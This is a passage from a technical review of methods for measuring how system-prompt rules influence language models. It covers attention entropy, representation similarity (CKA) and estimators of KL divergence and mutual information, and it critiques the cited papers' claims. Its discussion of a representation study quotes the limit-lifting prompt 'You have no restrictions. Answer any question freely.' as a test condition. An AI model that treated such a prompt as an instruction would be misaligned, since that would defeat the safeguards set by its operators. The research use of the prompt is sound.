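According to Proposition 3, a limited prompt length implies an optimal number of redundant anchors, the number that maximizes the mutual information between the prompt and the correct continuation. Twenty rules of 40 tokens each fit into 1,000 tokens, but with 20 redundant tokens added to each rule, only 16 fit. The proof sketch includes this truncation, but its equation for the optimum balances only fidelity against entropy. In the sketch, redundancy lowers attention entropy, which contradicts Proposition 2. More fundamentally, mutual information with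 the *correct* continuation is a property of the prompt and the task, so it doesn't change when a model attends more to a rule. Influence is measured by a different quantity, the mutual information between the prompt and the output.

### From attention to compliance

Diederich connects these measures to behaviour in a bound for systems that retrieve their rules from a store. If $r$ is the probability of retrieving the right rule and $\beta$ is a positive constant, then

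$$P(\text{comply}) \ge r\,\pi\,e^{-\beta H_{\text{att}}}$$

where $\pi$ is pointer fidelity. The paper posits this relationship without deriving it, and a counterexample is easy to construct. The model from the previous section that always replies in the next language on the list might give all its attention to the one token that names the required language. With perfect retrieval, the bound then requires 100% compliance, but the model never complies. Attention can bring the rule's content to the current position without determining what later layers do with it.

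The paper's bound for heads that can attend only to nearby tokens has a simpler flaw. It compares an anchor with one competing token, but a head divides its weight among all visible tokens. In the one-anchor row of the table, with every position visible, the bound would guarantee 99% fidelity, but the true figure is 50%.

The final theorem concerns "hot reloading", in which software tests the rules, inserts them into the prompt again at each interaction and passes the model's reply to a verifier. Diederich assumes that the verifier never accepts a reply that breaks a rule. Write $C$ for a compliant reply and $V$ for an accepted one:

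$$P(C) = P(V) + P(\text{not }V)\,P(C \mid \text{not }V)$$

The last factor is the share of rejected replies that comply. According to the proof, revising the rules drives this share to zero, so compliance approaches 1. But when the share is zero, compliance equals $P(V)$, the acceptance rate. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of replies and 20% of the rejected ones comply, which makes total compliance 76%. If the verifier improves until it rejects no compliant replies, it accepts 76%, and compliance is still 76%. Compliance approaches 1 only if the acceptance rate does, and the proof doesn't establish that. A shop could withhold every rejected reply so that customers saw only compliant ones, but that improvement would come from the filter and wouldn't change the rules' effect on the model.

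### Experiments with localist language models

*Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025) applies the same measures to a proposed type of model. Ordinary language models spread each concept over many internal units, while a localist model gives each concept its own. A penalty during training pushes each head to keep its attention within one block of positions, and the locality dial, $\lambda$, controls the strength of the penalty. The paper derives an upper limit on attention entropy and a lower limit on pointer fidelity, which hold if anchors in the correct block outscore their competitors by a wide enough margin. The derivation shows only that the upper limit on entropy rises with the number of anchors. The paper infers that entropy rises too, but it could stay well below the limit.

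Diederich's *First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (2025) followed with experiments on two-layer models with about 23 million parameters, trained to predict the next word in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each block was five consecutive positions, so the blocks did not correspond to rules or topics. The perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

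| Locality $\lambda$ | Attention entropy (bits) | Weighted fidelity | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (fully localist) | 5.36 | 5.40 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 2.23 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 1.61 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0.0 (ordinary) | 7.18 | 1.07 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Every fidelity in the table exceeds 1, which is impossible for a share of attention. The scores are this high because Diederich multiplied the attention on each anchor by an importance weight, and these weights add up to 1 within a block but were summed across blocks. The resulting score is therefore not the theory's pointer fidelity, and 5.40 cannot be read as a percentage. The paper also reports an entropy of 7.18 bits, which would need at least 145 positions, but its stated sequence length is 64, for which the maximum entropy is 6 bits.

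Even if the entropies are accurate, they do not reliably indicate how well these models predict text. From $\lambda = 0.8$ to $0.6$, attention entropy changed by 0.13 bits while perplexity fell by more than half. From $1.0$ to $0.8$, entropy changed by 1.65 bits while perplexity rose by 15%. The "rule-specified targets" in these experiments were anchor positions in encyclopedia text. Diederich gave the models no system prompts and did not test whether they obeyed instructions, so the claims about rule formats remain untested.

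### How system prompts change representations in 17 models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did use real system prompts. They ran 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 queries, with no system prompt and with each of 20 short ones, and compared the activations, the vectors that a layer produces for the tokens. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per token, holding a layer's activations under the two conditions after subtracting the average row. Then

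$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens have the same geometric arrangement in both conditions and falls towards 0 as the arrangements diverge.

Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95, and called the share of changed layers "penetration depth". To justify the threshold, they compared activations under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper puts the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by its own figures the distance is about 16, which is still far beyond noise. Other thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99 changed the percentages considerably but barely altered the ranking of the models.

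Penetration varied greatly with the kind of prompt. These averages cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
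| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The gap between persona and safety prompts persisted in the largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers, while safety prompts changed 9.1%. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. Prompt length does not explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average.

Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of prompt from the activations, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. They conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this explains why users can so often get around them. The experiment doesn't support that strong a conclusion. The queries covered general facts, reasoning and creative writing, so a rule against helping with hacking rarely applied, whereas a persona affects nearly every sentence of every reply.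 The low figure for safety may therefore reflect the choice of queries. The study also did not test whether the models obeyed the safety prompts or resisted attacks.

The CKA profile across layers for the instruction "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." had an average correlation of 0.997 with the profiles for the restrictive safety prompts. Usama and Chang take this to mean that the two kinds of instruction use the same computational pathways. But CKA, like KL divergence, ignores the direction of a change, so two instructions with opposite effects on the reply could have the same profile.

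In one test, Usama and Chang replaced the activations of the five most-changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then measured how much of the reply still looked like code. They repeated this with the five least-changed layers. Replacing the most-changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it moved the share of code by more than 42 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the least-changed layers. This is good evidence that the most-changed layers help produce the change in output, but it comes from ten programming questions per model and doesn't show which layers matter for safety rules.

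Penetration also correlated, at 0.761 across the 17 models, with how much a model's replies varied from one system prompt to another. Usama and Chang measured this variation by the lack of shared wording, so a model that broke every rule in a different way would score highly. The score is therefore closer to a measure of influence than of compliance. The correlation also compares models, whereas a developer usually wants to compare rules within one model. The models differed much less in output than in penetration. OLMo 2 had 16 times the penetration of SmolLM2 (68.8% against 4.2%) but only 1.4 times the variation score (0.683 against 0.493). System prompts changed SmolLM2's replies substantially even though nearly every layer stayed above the threshold.

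### Attention as a substitute for output measures

Several studies treat attention to instructions as a sign of the instructions' influence. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked one attention head in a Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between turns, and the paper hypothesizes that this is why models drift from their instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measures attention to the words stating each constraint, a quantity close to pointer fidelity, to study why reasoning before answering can make models worse at following instructions. *HIPO* (2026) compares attention to the system prompt before and after training a model to prioritize that prompt, but notes that attention weights are not strict causal proof.

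The best evidence that attention to instructions affects whether a model follows them comes from changing that attention. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the attention scores of all instruction tokens in every head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A constant of ln 10 multiplies the relative weight of those tokens by ten, so an instruction with 10% of a head's attention would get about 53%. Success at following instructions rose from 69% to 88% on tasks about expressing an emotion and from 86% to 92.5% on tasks about adopting an AI persona. It stayed at 62.5% on general questions and went from 64% to 62% on toxicity tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

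These results show that attention can affect compliance, but more attention doesn't always increase it. SpotLight, an older method that forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction, lowered success on the persona tasks from 86% to 79%. In one example, a strong setting made the model express deep sadness, as instructed, but ignore the user's question about art. Xiang found that extra attention to the instruction increased adherence in smaller models and slightly reduced predictive accuracy, but also made the models repeat the instruction in their replies. Such repetition raises a prompt's influence on the output without improving compliance.

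Using attention as a measurement is harder to justify than using it as a control. A head's contribution depends on the vector it takes from each position as well as on the weight. A token with 60% of the weight and a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than one with 5% of the weight and a vector of length 10. According to Xiang, sinks are an example, because they attract weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. Information can also travel indirectly. Once an early layer has copied part of the system prompt into a later token's representation, heads in the next layers can get it from that token while giving the prompt itself no weight. Pointer fidelity would then be zero even though the rule still affects the reply.

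Few studies directly compare a model's attention with its success at following instructions. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) did so for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, using 48 combinations of model and instruction. It concluded only that the evidence does not support a blanket claim that attention is indistinguishable between models that follow instructions and models that don't. It did not test what happens when attention alone changes.

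### Representation change as a substitute for output measures

Representations have a stronger theoretical link to outputs, provided that one measures the right layer. Xiang considers two prompts followed by the same text and takes $\delta$ to be the length of the difference between their final-layer vectors. Under a technical condition that keeps those vectors away from zero, the next-token distributions satisfy

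$$\mathrm{TV} \le K\delta$$

where $K$ depends on the model's weights and TV (total variation) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. If the final-layer vectors nearly coincide, a rule can hardly change the chance that the next token begins a violation. As with KL divergence, the limits for successive tokens add up over a long reply.

This guarantee works in only one direction, because internal changes can disappear before they reach the output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. When these models were told to think about a certain word while writing an unrelated sentence, the word's representation grew stronger in earlier layers but returned to its usual level by the final layer. The paper concludes that the representation had effectively no effect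 on the output. A measure that counts changed layers would still include such changes.

Penetration depth also lacks Xiang's guarantee, because CKA can miss changes that reach the output. Suppose a rule adds the same vector to every token's activations in the final layer. CKA subtracts the average before comparing, so it stays at 1. If the added vector raises the score of "Hello" relative to "Bonjour" by 2.2, and those are the only two options, the probability of starting in English goes from 50% to 90%. The English rule then has its full effect of 0.368 nats, but the measured penetration is zero. CKA also ignores rotations and uniform scaling. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that such shifts, rotations and uniform scalings explain much of the change that prompts cause in activations, across three language models and three models that also process images.

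This matters most for safety rules. Usama and Chang cite a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in activation space controls refusal, and they suggest that a safety prompt needs to move activations only along that direction. A rule that did this could work and still leave CKA almost unchanged. Small effects are even harder to detect because the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change in activations, as Usama and Chang prove. A change one-tenth as large lowers CKA by roughly one-hundredth as much. The paper's results also depended on the choice of measure. CKA agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance, which also ignores rotations, but had a correlation of only 0.03 with cosine similarity, which compares activation vectors directly.

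There is little practical reason to accept these uncertainties when measuring a rule's influence, because anyone who can read a model's attention weights and activations can normally also read its next-token probabilities and compare them with and without the rule. Internal measures are more useful for finding where in the model a rule takes effect, as was done for the programming questions by replacing activations.

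## Estimating the measures from a model's probabilities

Even with full access to a model's next-token probabilities, a researcher can't calculate a rule's KL divergence exactly, because the definition sums over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible replies of exactly 20 tokens, and replies can be much longer. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact methods exist for a few very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but they don't expect such methods for neural models. Researchers therefore estimate the divergence from a sample of replies.

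### Sampling replies and averaging the log-ratios

The standard method is Monte Carlo estimation. A reply $y$ has probability $p(y)$ with the rule in the system prompt and $p_0(y)$ without it.

1. Fix the query, the maximum length and the sampling settings.
2. Sample $M$ replies with the rule present and record the log-probability of every token.
3. Give the model the prompt without the rule, followed by each sampled reply, and record the log-probabilities it assigns to the same tokens.
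4. Add up the log-probabilities of each reply in both conditions, subtract the second total from the first, and average the differences:

$$\hat D_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(y^{(m)})}{p_0(y^{(m)})}$$

Step 3 takes little compute because the model generates nothing and can process a whole reply in one pass. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) uses this procedure to compare two versions of a model, each run in different software. A researcher who compares two prompts can use the same software for both, which is safer because small numerical differences add up over a long reply. A behavioural test also needs sampled replies, so the researcher can use one batch to estimate both influence and compliance.

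The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true divergence. Its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by $M$, so halving the error takes four times as many replies.

Suppose the shop's assistant answers the French message with two tokens, a greeting and a punctuation mark, and then stops. The English rule raises the probability of "Hello" over "Bonjour" from 0.5 to 0.9. It also makes the English replies calmer, so that a full stop follows "Hello" with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. After "Bonjour" the two punctuation marks stay equally likely. The last three columns show what each estimator returns from a single sampled reply, in nats:

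| Reply | Probability with the rule | Probability without | Monte Carlo | Control variate, $\alpha=1$ | Rao–Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello. | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.058 | 0.405 | 0.561 |
| Hello! | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.329 | 0.060 | 0.561 |
| Bonjour. | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.609 | 2.391 | 0.368 |
| Bonjour! | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.609 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

Each of these columns averages 0.542 nats, the true divergence, when weighted by the probabilities with the rule. But the Monte Carlo values have a standard deviation of 0.889 nats, and 28% of single replies give a negative estimate, even though the divergence can't be negative.

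### Control variates

A control variate is an extra term with a known average that tends to be high when the main term is low. Adding it cancels some of the noise. John Schulman proposed one for KL divergence in 2020, and many libraries for training language models now include it:

$$\hat D_{\text{CV}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\log\frac{p(y^{(m)})}{p_0(y^{(m)})} + \alpha\left(\frac{p_0(y^{(m)})}{p(y^{(m)})} - 1\right)\right]$$

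If the rule makes no reply impossible, the term in round brackets averages zero over replies sampled with the rule, so the estimator stays unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. Schulman set $\alpha$ to 1, which ensures the estimate is never negative. The value that minimizes the variance depends on the two distributions, and a researcher can estimate it from a pilot sample. In the example it is 0.60, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.30, compared with 0.63 for $\alpha=1$.

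Setting $\alpha$ to 1 can badly underestimate the divergence for the most effective rules. Suppose a rule cuts violations from 50% to 0.1%, and the only two possible replies are "obeys" and "violates". The true divergence is 0.685 nats. About nine times in ten, a sample of 100 replies contains no violation, and the estimate is then 0.193 nats, whereas plain Monte Carlo gives 0.692. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because each rare violation that is sampled adds a very large correction, since violations are 500 times more probable without the rule.

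### Rao–Blackwellization

The estimator that Amini and colleagues propose reduces noise by using probabilities that the model has already computed. At each position, plain Monte Carlo uses the log-ratio of the one token that the software happened to draw. The new estimator replaces this with the average log-ratio over all tokens the software could have drawn there, which is the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

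$$\hat D_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<n})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<n})\right)$$

Here $y^{(m)}_{<n}$ is the part of the reply before position $n$, and the sum includes the position where the reply ends. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellization.

In the example, the first position contributes 0.368 nats whichever greeting the software draws. The second contributes 0.193 nats after "Hello" and nothing after "Bonjour". The estimate is therefore 0.561 or 0.368 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.058. Reaching a standard deviation of 0.05 would take two replies with this estimator and more than 300 with plain Monte Carlo.

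The estimator is unbiased and never negative. It needs no extra passes through the model, but it needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, in both conditions, so a service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens doesn't provide enough information.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They used 512 short prompts and drew 4,000 samples for each. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation, in nats:

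| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, best $\alpha$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, $\alpha=1$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The fall from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the number of samples needed for a given precision, which is a useful gain but much smaller than in the two-token example. The control variate gave no improvement at its best setting and much worse estimates at $\alpha=1$. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. Missing rare replies, as in the example with few violations, would also lower the estimate. The figures aggregate over all the prompts, so the spread for a single query would be larger.

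### A variance guarantee with an exception

Amini and colleagues also claim to prove that the Rao–Blackwellized estimator never has a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, which has two of the same authors, gives a counterexample showing that the claim is false in general.

The guarantee can fail, as an invented example shows. With a rule in place, a model opens with "Yes" or "No" equally often and always adds a full stop. Without the rule, it opens with "Yes" 80% of the time and adds a full stop to a quarter of the "Yes" replies and all of the "No" replies. "Yes." and "No." each have probability 0.5 with the rule and 0.2 without it, so both have a log-ratio of 0.916 nats and plain Monte Carlo is exact after one sample. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate varies with the sample, giving 1.609 nats for "Yes."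 and 0.223 nats for "No.".

Averaging over possible tokens never raises the variance of the term at any one position, but the variance of the total also depends on the covariance between terms at different positions. Here the two log-ratios offset each other, and averaging removes that offset. The original proof fails where it replaces independent draws for each position with a single reply, whose positions can be correlated.

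The later paper repairs the guarantee by mixing the two estimators:

$$\hat D_{\text{MC}} - \alpha\left(\hat D_{\text{MC}} - \hat D_{\text{RB}}\right)$$

With the best $\alpha$, the mixture is never noisier than plain Monte Carlo. An increase in variance seems to be uncommon in practice. In experiments on several pairs of models, estimators of this type reduced the variance for KL divergence and related measures in every configuration tested. The largest reduction gave the precision of 17 times as many Monte Carlo samples. These experiments compared models, not prompts, so a researcher who measures a rule's effect should still compare the variances of the two estimators on a pilot sample.

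### Mutual information and the next-token shortcut

Estimating mutual information takes more work because the reference is the average output over a pool of prompts. The researcher draws $K$ prompts, samples replies under each, and scores every reply under all $K$ prompts. With $p_i$ for the output distribution under prompt $i$, each reply sampled under that prompt contributes

$$\log\frac{p_i(y)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j(y)}$$

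and the estimate is the average over all replies. With 100 prompts and ten replies for each, this takes 100,000 scoring passes.

An estimate from too few prompts is too low on average, however many replies the researcher samples. Suppose half the prompts in a large pool produce English replies 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Two prompts drawn at random come from the same half 50% of the time, which makes the estimate zero, so the estimate averages 0.184 nats, half the true value. The estimate also can't exceed $\ln K$ for $K$ prompts, which is 2.08 nats for eight prompts.

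Du and colleagues estimated susceptibility from 600 contexts per query without sampling replies. They considered only the distribution of the answer's first token, which the model computes in one pass per context. This replaces the sum over all strings with a sum over the vocabulary, which can be computed exactly.

The shortcut fails when different answers begin with the same token. If one context makes the model answer "New York" and another makes it answer "New Delhi", the first token is "New" both times. The estimated mutual information is then zero, but the true value for two equally likely contexts is 0.693 nats. For complete replies, any error is an underestimate, because ignoring later tokens can only lower the divergence. In the two-token example, the first token accounts for 0.368 of the 0.542 nats.

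The shortcut can also overestimate a context's effect if the researcher cares only about which answer the model gives. For example, a context that changes "Paris" to "The capital is Paris" changes the first token but not the answer. The shortcut is reasonable for one-word answers and for rules about how a reply starts, but it suits few other system-prompt rules.

### Fisher susceptibility

Liu and colleagues looked for a way to estimate susceptibility without sampling any contexts. They treat a context as a small disturbance of the model's input. Let the vector $\theta$ represent the query at the input, let $\delta$ be the change that a context makes to it, and let $f_\theta$ be the resulting distribution over answers. The divergence between $f_{\theta+\delta}$ and $f_\theta$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero. Since zero is also its minimum, its slope there is zero, and the first term that remains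 in a Taylor expansion is the second-order one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f_{\theta+\delta}\,\|\,f_\theta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J\,\delta, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim f_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(a)^\top\right]$$

$J$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the probabilities of the answers respond to a nudge of the input in each direction. If the disturbances have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ across contexts, the average of the right-hand side is

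$$\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma J) + m^\top J\,m\right]$$

Liu and colleagues then set $m$ to zero and $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix, and drop the factor of one half. This leaves the Fisher susceptibility:

$$\chi^* = \mathrm{Tr}(J) = \sum_a f_\theta(a)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(a)\rVert^2$$

In practice they sum over only the most likely first tokens.

The choice of $m$ and $\Sigma$ assumes that contexts shift the input equally in every direction and have no net effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "not theoretically motivated" and rely on experiments to justify it. It also hides the fact that their derivation compares each context with the query alone instead of with the average over contexts. Like using an empty prompt as the reference, this adds any effect the contexts share. To second order, that shared effect is the $m^\top J\,m$ term, which disappears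 only because the paper sets $m$ to zero. A pool of system prompts that all contain the same effective rule would violate the assumption that $m$ is zero.

Contexts can also cause large changes. For example, a rule that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 shifts the difference between two token scores by 2.2. For that shift, the second-order formula gives 0.603 nats, while the true divergence is 0.368 nats.

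The method ran 70 times faster than Monte Carlo with 256 contexts per query and 30 times faster than Monte Carlo with 128. For LLaMA-3-8B models, 48,800 queries took 20 minutes instead of 10 hours. The method needs about twice the memory of an ordinary pass, and it needs gradients, which only someone with the model's weights can compute.

To check the accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared both estimates on factual queries in 14 models. Open queries ask for an answer ("What is the capital of…?") and closed queries ask for yes or no. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct the correlations across queries were:

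| Queries | Pearson | Spearman (ranks) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Closed | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.68 |

With a Pearson correlation of 0.51, a straight-line fit explains only about a quarter of the variation between open queries. For closed queries, it explains about a seventh, although the paper calls these correlations strong. Across all the models, Pearson correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 for open queries and from 0.20 to 0.40 for closed ones. Pooling the two types can make the agreement look better than it is, because open queries score much higher than closed ones on the Monte Carlo measure. For the largest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation is 0.71 over all queries but 0.50 and 0.36 within the two types.

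The paper's main finding about models is that larger ones are no less susceptible. Average susceptibility was 0.30 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 0.34 for the largest (6.9 billion). These averages come from the Monte Carlo estimates, so they don't depend on the Fisher approximation.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, increases susceptibility. They have less evidence for this because they compared only two pairs of models. In LLaMA 3, average susceptibility rose only from 0.37 to 0.39, and for closed queries it fell from 0.13 to 0.10. In LLaMA 2, the average appears to rise from 0.34 to 0.57, but 0.57 doesn't match the reported averages of 0.61 for open queries and 0.23 for closed ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average should be about 0.42.

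Monte Carlo susceptibility was slightly but consistently lower for real people and places than for invented ones, as Du and colleagues had found, but Fisher susceptibility was about the same for both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this discrepancy between the two estimates could be a failure of the approximation.

Fisher susceptibility can help a researcher find queries whose answers are easy to change. It can't measure a particular rule's effect, because its formula contains no contexts.

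### Direction, length and sampling settings

A KL estimate also depends on several choices that papers don't always report. The first is direction. Sampling replies without the rule and scoring them with it estimates the opposite divergence, which can rank rules quite differently. The table takes a model that violates a rule half the time when the rule is absent:

| Violations with the rule | Replies sampled with the rule (nats) | Replies sampled without it (nats) |
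|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.1% | 0.685 | 2.761 |
| 0.01% | 0.692 | 3.912 |

The usual direction gives nearly the same value for a rule that fails once in 100 replies as for one that fails once in 10,000. The opposite direction grows by about 1.15 nats with every tenfold reduction in violations, so it is more informative about rules that already work well. Averaging the two directions is another option. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* makes its Monte Carlo estimates symmetric before comparing them with an approximation that is based on log-likelihoods and takes less compute. The estimates and the approximation had a rank correlation of 0.94 in the paper's main comparison of models and 0.83 in another with 24 models.

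Cutting replies off at a maximum length can only lower the result, because it drops some terms from the sum over positions and none of those terms is negative on average. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare replies of different lengths, but this dilutes effects that occur at only a few positions. If the 0.542 nats from the two-token greeting were the rule's whole effect on a 200-token reply, the average would be 0.0027 nats per token.

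Training can have such concentrated effects on a model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. More than 83% or more than 98% of positions showed almost no change, depending on the training method. The average change was largest at the start of replies and rose again slightly at the end. Replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's was enough to recover the gains in accuracy. If rules act similarly, a per-token average would obscure most of their effect.

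Temperature can change the divergence severalfold. Suppose a rule raises the probability of one of two tokens from 0.5 to 0.9 at temperature 1. The divergence is 0.368 nats at that temperature, 0.627 at temperature 0.5, and 0.131 at temperature 2. The researcher also has to score replies at the temperature used to sample them. Sampling at 0.5 and scoring at 1 gives 0.561 nats, which isn't the divergence at either temperature.

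Truncated sampling can make the divergence infinite. Top-$p$ sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.95, and gives the rest a probability of zero. Suppose the shop adds the rule "reply in Finnish". Without the rule, the Finnish greeting "Hei" has a probability of 1% and isn't among the tokens kept, so its probability becomes zero. With the rule, the model uses "Hei", so the log-ratio divides by zero.

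The researcher can avoid this by using the full distributions, but those don't describe the output users see. The Qwen Pilot Team kept the truncation and used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which never exceeds 0.693 nats and stays finite when one distribution gives a token zero probability. The team's findings held when it changed the threshold or used estimates of the full distributions.

### Hidden reasoning before the answer

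When a model reasons before it answers, often without showing the reasoning to the user, the researcher has to decide whether to count the reasoning as part of the output. The divergence for the reasoning and answer together is at least as large as for the answer alone, and it is easier to estimate because the model assigns a probability to the whole text. But much of that divergence may come from changes in how the model phrases its reasoning.

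Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, provide a way to separate these changes by dividing the vocabulary into scaffolding (formatting and connectives such as "wait" and "thus") and content (everything else). The divergence at each position then splits into three terms, as it does for obedient and disobedient replies. One term measures the change in how often the model uses scaffolding. The other two measure the changes within scaffolding and within content, each weighted by that group's probability when the prompt includes the rule.

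Suppose a rule's only effect is to raise "Wait" from 50% to 90% of the connectives the model uses to start a new thought. If connectives have half the probability at those positions, each position adds 0.184 nats to the KL divergence. Fifty such positions add 9.2 nats, even if every answer stays the same.

Entropy splits in the same way, and Papamichalis and Ruane measured the shares. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solving school mathematics problems, content accounted for 62% of the entropy of the reasoning, the choice between scaffolding and content for 20%, and the choice of scaffolding for 18%. In GPT-2, measured on reference solutions rather than its own output, the content share was 86%. They did not measure how a rule's KL divergence splits, so scaffolding's share of it is unknown.

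Discarding the scaffolding would be a mistake, though, because the choice of a connective such as "wait" or "thus" helps determine what comes next. In the same reasoning model, the connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it. The division between scaffolding and content also depends on a hand-picked list, and anything not on the list counts as content. All the tested models had at most 3 billion parameters and worked on mathematics, whereas system prompts matter most for large models and customer conversations.

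To measure the answer alone, the researcher averages over the reasoning by sampling many chains in each condition, finding the probability of the answer after each chain, and averaging those probabilities before taking the logarithm. With few chains, the logarithm of the average comes out too low, especially for answers that only a few chains lead to. Pass uses medians instead and proves that a feasible number of chains brings the sampled median close to the true one with high probability. Small samples give modest precision. With 64 chains per condition, the sampled median lies between roughly the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the true distribution 95% of the time.

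Sampling one reasoning chain and comparing the answer's probability after it with and without the rule can miss most of the rule's influence, because the chain may already contain the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane found this problem when they fed models their own reasoning and asked for the answer again. The reasoning model's full chains still contained the correct answer 84% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the formal answer box. When they also deleted every restatement of the correct answer and the final sentence, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 41.2%. If a rule changed the answer by changing the reasoning, holding such a chain fixed would make the rule seem to have almost no effect.

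## Estimating the measures from sampled text alone

The estimators in the previous section need the model's token probabilities. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these, but a company that offers its model only as an online service can choose not to return them. A researcher who receives only text has to estimate a rule's influence from the replies.

### Which services return token probabilities

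OpenAI's API accepts requests for the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens per position, but some models reject them. According to its reference page *Create chat completion*, which lists GPT-6 Astra among the available models, support for individual settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In tests that developers posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5 models returned an error stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each token they wrote, and the requests shown in the thread had reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives per position, but requests for two failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 then returned 20, but requests to its smaller version still failed.

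These are users' tests, and they don't cover GPT-6 Astra. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that a request for 20 alternatives worked with GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering. OpenAI has scheduled that model's shutdown for 23 October 2026. The forum evidence for Google's models is older. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the logprobs setting when called through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, but this doesn't show what Google's own interface returns. Access varies by model and changes over time, so a researcher should send a test request before designing a study.

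Even 20 alternatives per position are not enough for most of the estimators, because the service returns probabilities only for the text the model has just written. Monte Carlo estimation also needs the probability of that text under the other prompt. A direct comparison is guaranteed only at the first token, before the model has written anything under either prompt. If a model returns probabilities only with reasoning off, the researcher measures a different configuration from the one many users have.

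### Counting replies by category

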